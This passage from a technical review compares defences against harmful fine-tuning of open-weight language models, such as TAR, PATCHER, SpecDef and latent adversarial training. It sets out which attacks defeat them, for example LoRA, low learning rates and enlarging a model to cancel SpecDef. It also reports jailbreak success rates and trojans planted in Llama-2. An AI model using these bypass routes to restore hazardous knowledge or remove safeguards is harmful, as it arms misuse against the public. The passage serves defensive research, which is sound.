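However, the two-stage attack was no longer a held-out proxy once its success led the developers to change the training. The other test attacks were not entirely held out either. The developers chose many of them early on but added some as they found attacks that broke intermediate versions. That is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it means the final average probably overstates TAR's robustness somewhat.

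### Where the protection stopped

The individual results are more informative than the average. The next table groups all 26 attacks by how they differed from the training proxies, besides being longer. Each figure is the percentage accuracy on the biology part of WMDP after the attack, averaged over three seeds.

| Difference from the training proxies | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|
| None | 25, 25 |
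| Hazardous text from a new source | 24, 24 |
| Only text the model was meant to retain | 24, 24 |
| A short warm-up | 25, 25 |
| Half or double the batch size | 24 to 28 |
| Two stages in the opposite order | 28, 30 |
| Two other optimisers | 24 to 28 |
| Adadelta, a further optimiser | 43, 44 |
| A schedule that restarts the learning rate | 52, 53 |
| A much lower learning rate | 60, 61 |
| LoRA | 62, 68 |

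Tamirisa and colleagues describe the results as close to chance for nearly all attacks. This overstates TAR's robustness, since eight of the 26 attacks raised accuracy above 40%, and LoRA restored almost all of the lost accuracy. TAR held up well when the attacker's data changed, even when the hazardous text came from a source excluded from TAR's training. It did much worse under some changes to how the attack updated the weights, which the six proxies barely varied.

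The failures were less complete in other subjects. TAR models without hazardous chemistry or cybersecurity knowledge stayed at or below 30% accuracy when the learning rate was low. LoRA raised their accuracy to between 32% and 38%, while the undefended models scored about 47%. The same gap in the proxies therefore caused different amounts of damage in different subjects, and a developer could not have predicted the amount from the list of proxies alone.

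Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that future work could easily fix these weaknesses by adding proxies, as they did for the two-stage attack. Their result supports this for one kind of attack, but they found that weakness by trying the attack. The same approach can't help with an attack that nobody on the team has thought to simulate.

### How long a simulated run should be

The TAR paper also compared versions trained against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. Each version then faced a 1,000-step attack using hazardous biology text from a held-out source. The attacker's loss always stayed high for a while before falling, and longer simulated attacks made this plateau higher and the fall later. The experiment shows that longer simulation delays an attack, but because it tracked the attacker's loss and not WMDP accuracy, it doesn't show how much knowledge the attacker finally recovers.

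With 64 simulated steps, the plateau was consistent for about 500 steps of real attack, so in this case the protection lasted roughly eight times as long as the simulation. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack with five seeds, the runs looked alike for about the first 500 steps and then spread apart.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends this approach with PATCHER, which simulates 300-step attacks on the full weights. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B against a real 2,000-step attack, simulating 50 steps gave little protection. Results improved quickly between 50 and 300 simulated steps, then levelled off.

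The paper also derives a bound that helps to explain both findings. Suppose the real attack has T steps, the simulated one has t, and both use plain gradient descent with the same data and the same small learning rate η. The relative error in the defender's first-order gradient is then at most about

η · [M₋T + M₊G(T − t)]

where M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradients relative to the defender's. The first term comes from treating Δ as a constant and remains even when the two attacks are equally long. The second comes from stopping the simulation early, and it shrinks as t approaches T. If a 64-step simulation stands in for a 500-step attack, the second term is still 87% of what it would be with no simulated steps at all.

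The bound assumes that the simulated and real attackers use the same data, which a developer can't arrange. PATCHER suggests this mismatch as a reason why the gains level off. A longer simulated run can also drift further from the path that an attacker with different data would take. A developer facing unknown data may therefore gain more from adding a second dataset than from doubling the length of a run, though these experiments don't compare the two directly.

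### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) first released their paper as a preprint under the same title, claiming that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after thousands of steps. In the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, they reduced this to hundreds of steps. The main biology results changed as follows.

| | Preprint, 2024 | Final version, 2025 |
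|---|---|---|
| Number of test attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Steps per attack | 1,000, or 5,000 in two cases | 500 |
| Average accuracy after attack | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| Same, without retain-then-forget | 50.2 | 44.9 |
| Matching attack, without and with | 63.9 and 24.7 | 58.7 and 29.7 |

The shorter attacks in the final version did more damage on average, probably in part because the developers had corrected the shuffling fault mentioned earlier. That fault had limited the preprint's test attacks to presenting examples in orders that had already occurred during TAR's training. After the correction, results at 1,000 steps varied too much to support the old claim.

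The second fault was that the data for preserving general ability contained a significant amount of the material the model was supposed to forget. Training with TAR therefore reinforced some of the knowledge it was meant to remove, and this caused the sensitivity to prompt format that Qi and colleagues found.

The corrections also roughly halved the apparent benefit of the added proxy, from 18.9 points on the overall average to 9.7. The effect is more credible than it was in the preprint because it survived the corrections. But the two sets of tests differ in length as well as in shuffling and data, so the change in the numbers can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

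### What the model loses

TAR makes a model less capable before anybody attacks it. Tamirisa and colleagues measured this on MMLU, leaving out the subjects related to the knowledge they were removing. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 points, from 67.3% to 54.7% for the biology model, from 68.2% to 56.5% for chemistry and from 68.2% to 60.7% for cybersecurity. As the earlier retests showed, MMLU can miss much larger losses in other skills.

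The developer can recover some general ability by giving the safety loss less weight. With λ_TR set to 1, the biology model scored 62.5% on MMLU, nearly eight points higher than with λ_TR set to 4. But its average accuracy on hazardous biology questions after attack also rose, from 35.2% to 39.9%. Many developers might prefer the lower setting, since the main model's extra resistance is small compared with the ability it loses.

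Random Mapping alone lowered MMLU accuracy to 59.7%, so the simulated attacks are not the only source of the loss. The two stages also have different effects. With Random Mapping but no simulated attacks, a model's score on hazardous biology rose from 27.3% before an attack to 61.6% afterwards. With simulated attacks but no Random Mapping, the score fell from 47.3% to 35.5%, which is odd for a defence but fits the idea of a model that destroys itself.

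TAR's developers acknowledge that models that still lack hazardous knowledge after an attack usually have low general ability too. An attacker therefore gets a damaged model, but so might an honest customer whose data include some hazardous material. Fine-tuning on clean data did not cause this damage in economics, the one subject they tested. The biology model's economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

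The results for refusals are much weaker, with TAR making the model slightly safer after tampering but considerably less safe before it. The simulated attacks trained the model on harmful answers, and the safety loss rewarded it for still preferring refusals afterwards, using the formula from direct preference optimization. The three simulated attacks used one dataset at three learning rates. Across five test attacks with different harmful data, jailbreak prompts succeeded after the attack an average of 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before the attacks, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the ordinary one. The TAR model also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of ten, with 6.3 compared with 8.1.

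Knowledge removal may be easier to make durable than refusal. A model that has really lost knowledge has to learn it again, while a model that refuses still has the knowledge and only needs to stop refusing. But the refusal version also had half as many proxies and far fewer rounds of training, so the comparison isn't a fair test of this explanation.

### How later methods choose their proxies

Booster, a defence from the same period as TAR, simulates only one step on harmful data and trains the model so that such a step has little effect. This requires little simulation, but it assumes that the first step is a good guide to the rest of the attack, and the evidence is against that assumption. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 20 passes of LoRA training on data that was one-tenth harmful, Llama-3.1-8B models gave harmful answers 62% of the time with Booster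 and 71% with no special defence, averaged over four tasks. PATCHER's developers found no clear advantage for Booster over ordinary safety training when the attacker changed the full weights.

AntiDote (2025) trains a second network to generate harmful LoRA weights for the model, rather than running a fine-tuning attack. It alternates this with training the model to stay safe when those weights are added. PATCHER classes AntiDote among the defences designed mainly for low-compute fine-tuning methods such as LoRA. Unlike a fixed list of attacks, AntiDote's simulated attacker can adapt as the defence improves, but all its attacks are LoRA updates. Full-weight training can change a model in ways that a LoRA update can't.

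PATCHER saves effort by reusing each attack. It fine-tunes the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model to answer safely both as it is and with δ added:

L(θ) = α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

L_safe is the loss on safe answers, and the developers set α to 0.5. They kept the same δ for 1,000 training steps before simulating a new attack, and did this 15 times. The simulated attacks took 4,500 steps in total, less than a tenth of TAR's 48,000. The developer with six runs of 1,000 steps could manage that many, not counting the defence steps. Using the same δ for longer weakens the protection. After the real attack, harmful answers on one benchmark came to 8.8% when the developers had replaced δ every 200 steps, and 18.2% when they had replaced it every 1,000.

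PATCHER's results depend heavily on the attacker's data. The simulated attacks used BeaverTails, a public dataset that includes harmful questions and answers. The next table shows the percentage of harmful answers on BeaverTails after a real attack with each of three datasets. Some of the researchers who made BeaverTails also made PKU-SafeRLHF, while Toxic-DPO has a separate origin.

| Attacker's data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
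|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, separate examples | 56.0 | 18.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 37.1 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 71.4 |

A developer who tested only with new examples from BeaverTails would expect PATCHER to prevent about two-thirds of the harm. On this benchmark, PATCHER prevented about a sixteenth of the harm from Toxic-DPO, although it did better on two other benchmarks. TAR's biology models were fairly robust to hazardous text from a new source, so robustness to new data may depend as much on the safety property and the method as on the number of datasets in the simulation.

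Lu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful data restored harmful behaviour in every trial, even when they restricted it to a tiny, randomly chosen part of the space of possible weight changes. If almost any direction of weight change can restore harmful behaviour, a defence built against a short list of proxies would probably block the directions those simulated attacks take and leave many others open. The argument is most convincing against defences that restrict particular directions or distances. It doesn't show whether longer simulated attacks could make a whole region of weights safe.

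Their own method avoids the problem by assuming more control over the later training. It picks a few dangerous prompts and, throughout that training, keeps the model's final internal states on those prompts close to their original values. With eight such prompts, the share of harmful answers stayed below 7% on all four tasks. Whoever runs the later training has to add this constraint, so the method suits a company that runs a fine-tuning service, but it can't protect weights that an attacker has downloaded.

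*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) blocks the learning signal from harmful examples. Training passes gradients backwards through the network from its output, so Huang and colleagues insert a fixed layer near the output that stops gradients from harmful examples but lets ordinary ones through. The layer detects harmful examples from the model's internal states, using a threshold that the developer sets with its own harmful data. A second component restores the model's normal output.

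This approach replaces the simulated run with assumptions about who will do the training and how. It assumes that the protected layer stays in place and that the attacker doesn't bypass or retrain it. It also assumes that the attacker uses supervised fine-tuning with limited resources, on the order of 100 harmful examples, and that those examples resemble the developer's. These assumptions might hold where a provider keeps technical control over part of the model, but not in an ordinary open-weight release, where anyone can edit every layer.

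*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecDef, a method that makes all later training harder without using proxies or harmful data. SpecDef greatly enlarges the strongest effects of a few weight matrices and inserts extra layers that cancel the enlargement. The model's output stays the same, but its loss curves more sharply, so ordinary training steps overshoot, and steps small enough to be stable are too small to have any useful effect.

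They tested SpecDef on a Llama-3.1-8B model from which they had removed hazardous biology knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored the knowledge within about 120 steps at all five learning rates they tried. When SpecDef enlarged the chosen effects by a factor of 10,000, every run broke down within about 20 steps, before it could restore the knowledge. SpecDef itself barely changed the model's general ability. None of the earlier defences they tested, including TAR, worked at every learning rate.

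SpecDef doesn't require guessing the attacker's data, but it assumes that the attacker will train the model as released. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can undo it by enlarging the model. If the defence has raised the strongest effect of any weight matrix to M, making the model roughly k times as large can reduce it to the kth root of M. For example, tripling the size would reduce a factor of one million to 100. The theorem covers defences that slow training through the weight matrices. Under the paper's assumptions, this is the only way to slow training without limit while leaving the model's output unchanged.

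That weakness matters less when damage is accidental, because nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard. But SpecDef obstructs training on harmless data as well as harmful data, including a customer's attempt to teach the model tax law.

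## Transfer from one attack to others in adversarial training

Researchers have trained language models against simulated fine-tuning for only a few years and have tried few combinations of training proxy and test. The record is longer for image classifiers. Small changes to an image can fool a classifier, so researchers train it against one kind of change and then measure how well it withstands others.

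### The worst permitted change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. In adversarial training, the trainer creates such examples and trains the model to answer them correctly. For a model f with weights θ, images xᵢ and correct labels yᵢ, the aim is

min_θ Σᵢ max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where δ is a change to an image, Δ is the set of permitted changes and ℓ is the loss. The maximum represents an attacker who picks the most damaging permitted change for each image. The minimum represents a defender who picks the weights that do best against that attacker.

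To approximate the maximum, the trainer changes an image in small steps that raise the loss. If the change falls outside Δ, the trainer replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The trainer then holds the change, δ, fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Danskin's theorem (1967) justifies holding δ fixed, because the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the δ where the maximum occurs. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, note that the theorem strictly requires the exact maximum, which the trainer doesn't have, but that the method works well in practice against the kind of change used in training. TAR, the fine-tuning counterpart, also holds the attack fixed but lacks this justification, because its attacker and defender use different losses.

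Δ usually contains every change up to a size ε. The L∞ size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the L1 size is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Trainers use these sets as proxies for real attacks because they are convenient to compute with. Each set contains infinitely many changes, but a real attacker can make changes outside it, such as rotating the image or covering part of it with snow.

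### How far robustness carries over

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) trained a separate classifier against each of four kinds of attack and tested every classifier against all four. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Spatial attacks shift pixels slightly, and recolouring attacks alter the colours across an image. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier labelled correctly. The last column counts an image only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all four attacks.

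| Trained against | Unaltered images | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Spatial | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

The attacks differ in strength, so comparisons down a column mean more than comparisons along a row. L∞ training gave some protection against L2 changes but very little against spatial ones, and spatial training helped against almost no other attack. The L∞ classifier did nearly as well against recolouring as the classifier trained for it, but recolouring training gave little protection against L∞ changes. A developer who finds that robustness to one kind of fine-tuning carries over to another can't assume that it also carries over in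 the other direction.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for transfer. It uses six attacks that developers are supposed to keep out of training: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to an image's JPEG encoding, fog, snow and a patterned texture called Gabor noise. For each attack, the benchmark adds up a classifier's accuracy at six strengths and compares the total with the best total achieved by adversarial training against that attack. A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as these specialised defences.

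Kang and colleagues trained classifiers against L∞ changes of increasing size. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images, their score against L∞ attacks and their average score on the six held-out attacks.

| Size of L∞ changes in training | Unaltered images | L∞ score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
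| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Between sizes 4 and 16, the L∞ score rose by 17 points while the held-out score fell by almost 5 points. A developer who watched only the training proxy would have kept increasing the size. This is a good reason to save at least one of the six runs for a held-out proxy of a different kind.

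L2 training did better, with a best held-out score of 50.7. Training against both L∞ and L2 took twice as much compute and raised the score only to 50.9. Both limit the size of pixel changes, so the second proxy probably added little that the first had missed. There was plenty of room for improvement, since the specialised defences all scored above 80 against their own attacks.

### Training on several attacks

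A trainer with several attacks has to decide how to weight them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two rules. If the n attacks have permitted sets Δ₁ to Δₙ, the trainer can minimise the average loss

(1/n) Σⱼ max_{δ ∈ Δⱼ} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)

or the loss under whichever attack is worst for each image

maxⱼ max_{δ ∈ Δⱼ} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)

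The first rule suits the average-case aim, and the second suits the worst-case aim. Both rules require the trainer to run every attack on every image, so the compute needed grows in proportion to n.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some pairs of attacks, no classifier can withstand both. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, one strong feature usually equals the label, and d weak features each lean towards it by only α/√d, with much larger random noise. An L∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 2α/√d, which hardly changes the strong feature but reverses the weak features' combined evidence, so a classifier that relies on them fails. An L1 attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that relies on that feature fails too. This attacker can't do much to the weak features, because shifting them all would take a total change of 2α√d.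 No classifier can get its average error across the two attacks below 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

The conflict was milder with real images. Training one classifier on several attacks usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training a separate classifier for each. On CIFAR-10, for example, separate classifiers scored 71.0% against L∞ attacks and 66.2% against L1 attacks. If the two did not conflict, a single classifier could have scored up to 66.2% against an attacker who chooses between them, but the best one scored 61.1%.

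The next table compares the two rules by the percentage of images that a classifier labelled correctly under every attack used in its training. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Experiment | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, MNIST, L∞ and rotation | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 59.4 | 61.1 |
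| Maini and colleagues, MNIST, L∞, L2 and L1 | 34.9 | 42.1 |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR-10, L∞, L2 and L1 | 40.6 | 34.9 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, CIFAR-10, four attacks | 14.7 | 21.4 |

Training on the worst loss did better in five of the six comparisons, as expected, since it directly optimizes this measure. But Tramèr and Boneh tested on only 1,000 images, so their gaps of less than two points are weak evidence, and Maini and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. They think both rules tend to settle on poor solutions because each attack searches separately for its own best change. In their alternative, the attacker tries one step of each kind, keeps the most damaging, and repeats. Accuracy rose to 58.4% on MNIST and 47.0% on CIFAR-10, a bigger improvement than the difference between the two rules.

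A faster approach is to pick one attack at random for each training step, much as TAR picks a simulated run. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this left only 0.7% accuracy against the worst of four attacks, all of which the classifier had trained on. However, in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) got 30.8% with random choice on the same four kinds of attack. Training on the average loss gave about the same result (30.4%) but took four times as long, while training on the worst loss gave 37.4%. The experiments used different networks and attack strengths, so random choice may work well or very badly. A developer who uses it should test the finished model on each training proxy separately.

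A model that withstands each attack separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh gave the attacker a single budget to divide between rotation and L∞ changes. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Dividing the budget between L∞ and L1 changes lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixtures of unlike attacks should therefore be simulated in separate runs. For a language model, the obvious mixture to simulate is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

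Some of the robustness in these experiments was also only apparent. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST classifier on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, and it seemed to withstand L1 and L2 attacks that follow the gradient. Attacks that don't use the gradient cut its accuracy to about 50%. The classifier had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which made the gradient zero, so the search used in training couldn't find the damaging changes that still existed. Qi and colleagues found a similar weakness in TAR by using a longer warm-up.

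### One broader set

A trainer can choose one broad set instead of combining several narrow ones. Enlarging an L∞ or L2 set works poorly, because changes that look equally slight to a person can have very different L∞ or L2 sizes. A set that covered them all would have to be so large that the classifier would perform badly.

Laidlaw and colleagues used a measure called LPIPS, which compares the internal activations of a neural network when it processes two images:

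d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

Here φ(x) is a list of the network's activations, rescaled to balance the layers' contributions. To check the measure, the researchers showed people pairs of images and asked whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the average LPIPS distance had a 0.94 correlation with the share of people who noticed a difference. Perceptual adversarial training keeps the same min-max objective, but Δ now contains every change with an LPIPS distance of at most ε.

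Laidlaw and colleagues tried two versions on CIFAR-10, one that measured the distance with the classifier's own activations and one that used the activations of a separate network, AlexNet. They trained neither version on any of the four attacks in the table.

| Training | Unaltered images | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 |
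| Four attacks, worst loss | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

Against the worst of the four attacks, perceptual training did at least as well as training on all four, and it took a quarter of the time. On a larger dataset with five attacks, its accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. This is the best evidence from image studies that one well-chosen proxy can replace several.

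The AlexNet version of perceptual training was 23 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary training, and it protected against L∞ changes much less well than training on those changes alone. The classifiers also remained vulnerable to perceptual changes within their own permitted set. The strongest perceptual attack reduced even the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier to 9.8% accuracy.

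A developer who limits simulated fine-tuning by the number of examples or steps may have the same problem as a trainer who uses an L∞ set. For instance, Guo and colleagues' full-weight and LoRA runs on 100 harmless examples were equal by that measure but had very different effects. A better measure would put runs with similar effects on the model at similar distances from it. It is less clear where to set the limit. For images, a natural limit is the point where people begin to notice the change, but fine-tuning has no such limit because an attacker doesn't need to keep the change small.

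### A bound for unforeseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked how much worse an attack can be when the trainer hasn't prepared for it. Let A be the set of changes used in training and B a larger set that contains A, from which the attacker chooses. Split the classifier into a part h that computes features of the image and a part g that turns them into an answer. The variation of the features over B is

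V(h, B) = E[max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖]

where x₁ and x₂ are any two versions of an image that B permits and E is the average over images. If L_A and L_B are the average losses when the attacker picks the worst change from A and from B, the theorem gives

L_B − L_A ≤ ρσ · V(h, B)

The constant ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the classifier's output changes, and σ limits how fast the output can change as the features change. The theorem assumes that both limits exist.

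The bound holds because the most damaging version of an image in A and the most damaging version in B both belong to B. The distance between their features is therefore no greater than the maximum in the formula for V, so their losses differ by at most ρσ times that maximum. Averaging over images gives the bound.

The trainer can't calculate V(h, B) without knowing B. The paper therefore adds the assumption that an expansion function κ exists. This is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0 and

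V(h, B) ≤ κ(V(h, A))

for every h that training could produce. If κ exists, the trainer can lower the bound for the unknown attack by making the features vary less under the known one. It doesn't exist if A contains only the unaltered image, because the variation over A is then always zero, whatever happens over B. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proved that κ exists for L∞, L2 and similar sets when the features are a linear function of the image, under a mild condition. For real networks they have only measurements. In 315 saved classifiers for each of two training attacks, the variation over the larger set stayed below a gently sloping line.

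The researchers then added a penalty on variation to ordinary adversarial training. With L2 training on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy against a spatial attack from 0.8% to 34.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.5% to 85.2%. With L∞ training, accuracy against the worst of several attacks rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten points. They warn that the bound can be very loose, so these gains support the penalty better than the theorem does.

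To apply the theorem to fine-tuning, a developer would replace the image with the model's weights and the permitted changes with training runs. A would be the set of training proxies, and B would be the set of all runs within a stated limit. The developer would then need to measure three things.

To measure variation, the developer would record the model's output probabilities on a fixed set of safety prompts after each simulated run, find the largest difference between any two runs for each prompt, and average these differences over the prompts. The developer would have to compare final outputs because fine-tuning can change every layer, leaving no fixed g. They would also need a limit on how fast the safety loss can change with those probabilities.

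The hardest thing to measure is κ. The developer would have to put each of many versions of the model through both the training proxies and a much wider collection of runs, and the result would still cover only runs that the developer can simulate. The result might also be discouraging, because a κ that linked Guo and colleagues' small LoRA run to their full-weight run would probably have to be very steep.

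### Adding attacks as they appear

The 2022 theorem requires the unforeseen set to contain the known one. Dai and colleagues removed this requirement in a 2025 paper. They bounded the gap between the losses under any two attacks by a constant times the sum of two distances, plus a term for sampling error. Each distance is the furthest that one attack can move the classifier's output from its output on the unaltered image, averaged over images. Their bound suits fine-tuning better, because LoRA and full-weight training, each with a given budget, may each produce results that the other can't.

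The paper is about a defender who learns of new attacks one at a time. The researchers started with a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on L2 changes, then introduced spatial, L∞ and recolouring attacks in turn, briefly training the classifier further after each. They compared three ways to update it: training on the newest attack alone, training on the worst known attack for each image, and sampling one known attack at a time, favouring those that still did the most damage. They also tried penalising how far an attack moves the classifier's output. The table shows accuracy against the worst attack known at each stage, and total training time.

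| Update method | L2 only | Spatial added | L∞ added | Recolouring added | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack | 69.7 | 41.1 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 16.1 |
| Weighted sampling | 69.7 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Worst known attack | 69.7 | 51.3 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 26.8 |
| Newest attack, with penalty | 69.8 | 55.0 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| Weighted sampling, with penalty | 69.8 | 55.8 | 35.7 | 34.9 | 26.9 |

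Training on the newest attack alone destroyed most of the earlier robustness. The L∞ update, for instance, cut accuracy against spatial attacks from 54.5% to 11.2%. A developer who discovers a damaging kind of fine-tuning should therefore keep the old training proxies when adding a new one.

The penalty roughly doubled the initial training time. By the end, weighted sampling with the penalty had taken as long as training on the worst known attack without it, and had performed slightly worse. But its updates were quicker (the last took 3.4 hours, compared with 8.5), and it protected better against attacks that were still unknown. Before any training on spatial attacks, the classifier with the penalty scored 48.2% against them, compared with 2.1% for the one without it.

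Retraining from scratch with all four attacks and the worst-loss rule took 61 hours and reached 37.4%, only slightly more than the best sequence of updates. On two other image datasets, retraining from scratch worked better than updating. These results all come from image classifiers, and language models may forget earlier defences faster or more slowly.

### Changing activations instead of inputs

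Latent adversarial training brings the idea of a broader set to language models. The trainer changes the model's internal activations, not its prompt. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into early layers f and later layers g and used the objective

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢ)

They reason that a failure may be hard to trigger with an input but easy to trigger by changing the activations directly. The trainer could then guard against the failure without knowing which input causes it. The set of activation patterns is broader than it needs to be, because some of them can't result from any real input.

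Robustness to activation changes is another reason to expect some protection against fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that changes only the early layers can affect the later ones only through the activations they receive. If the later layers produce safe answers for every activation change up to size ε, fine-tuning the early layers can't make those answers unsafe unless it moves the activations by more than ε. The argument doesn't extend to full-weight fine-tuning, which changes the later layers too, and an attacker has no reason to keep the activation changes within ε.

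Casper and colleagues' results varied a lot by task. They judged each method by how well it combined accuracy on ordinary inputs with robustness. For an image classifier facing 18 held-out attacks from a later version of ImageNet-UA, latent training improved this measure by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier facing attacks written by people, the difference was only 1.1%.

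They also planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model give a particular response, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and tried to remove them without using the triggers. Latent training worked better than adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another. With some settings, both methods entrenched the trojans further. Latent training can therefore make an unforeseen failure worse, and a developer can't detect this without a held-out test.

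In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a simulated attacker that changes the model's activations to make a particular harmful answer more likely, instead of pushing the model away from a good answer in any direction. The model learns to give the safe answer despite the change. The researchers perturbed four layers spread through the network.

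The Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiment tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, that were not used in training. When the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's answer, the success rate was 48.8% for the original model, 13.5% after further refusal training and 6.8% when latent training was added. For prompts with a computer-optimised suffix, the rates were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3% with the combined training. The combined method also perturbed the model's initial representation of the prompt, which may account for part of the gain instead of the latent attacks. The Llama-3 experiment didn't test that separately.

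In a small test of transfer to fine-tuning from the same paper, Sheshadri and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B with two methods, each with and without latent training. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict hazardous text badly, and RMU scrambles its internal states on such text. They then fine-tuned each model on the same two hazardous examples for up to 20 steps and recorded its highest WMDP accuracy. The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cybersecurity.

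| Removal method | Biology after fine-tuning | Cybersecurity after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent with latent training | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| RMU with latent training | 43.0 | 31.0 |

On average, fine-tuning recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy without latent training and 59.9% with it. These models were trained without simulated fine-tuning, so robustness to changed activations did carry over to changed weights, but only to a limited extent. Fine-tuning with two examples and 20 steps still undid more than half of the removal, whereas TAR's developers tested it with attacks of 500 steps. The evidence is also thin, since each figure is an average of three runs, and for RMU on biology the standard errors were about six and seven points, as large as the apparent gain.

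## Randomising the training environments widely

The image classifiers were trained against a handful of attack types, while roboticists often train on thousands of different conditions. They train a robot's controller in a simulator because practice on a real machine is slow and can break it, but no simulator matches reality exactly. Domain randomisation addresses this mismatch by randomly varying the simulator's physics or appearance throughout training. A controller that copes with enough variation may also cope with reality, as if it were one more random draw. A developer could treat later training in the same way, drawing learning rates, datasets and run lengths at random instead of picking a few proxies by hand.

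### Unrealistic pictures and real objects

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks in simulation to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For every image they randomised the lights, the camera position, the surface textures and up to ten distractor objects. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checks, with no attempt at realism. On 480 real photographs the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot arm using two of the networks picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts.

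The researchers also removed one kind of variation at a time. The table shows the average error on real images in centimetres.

| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
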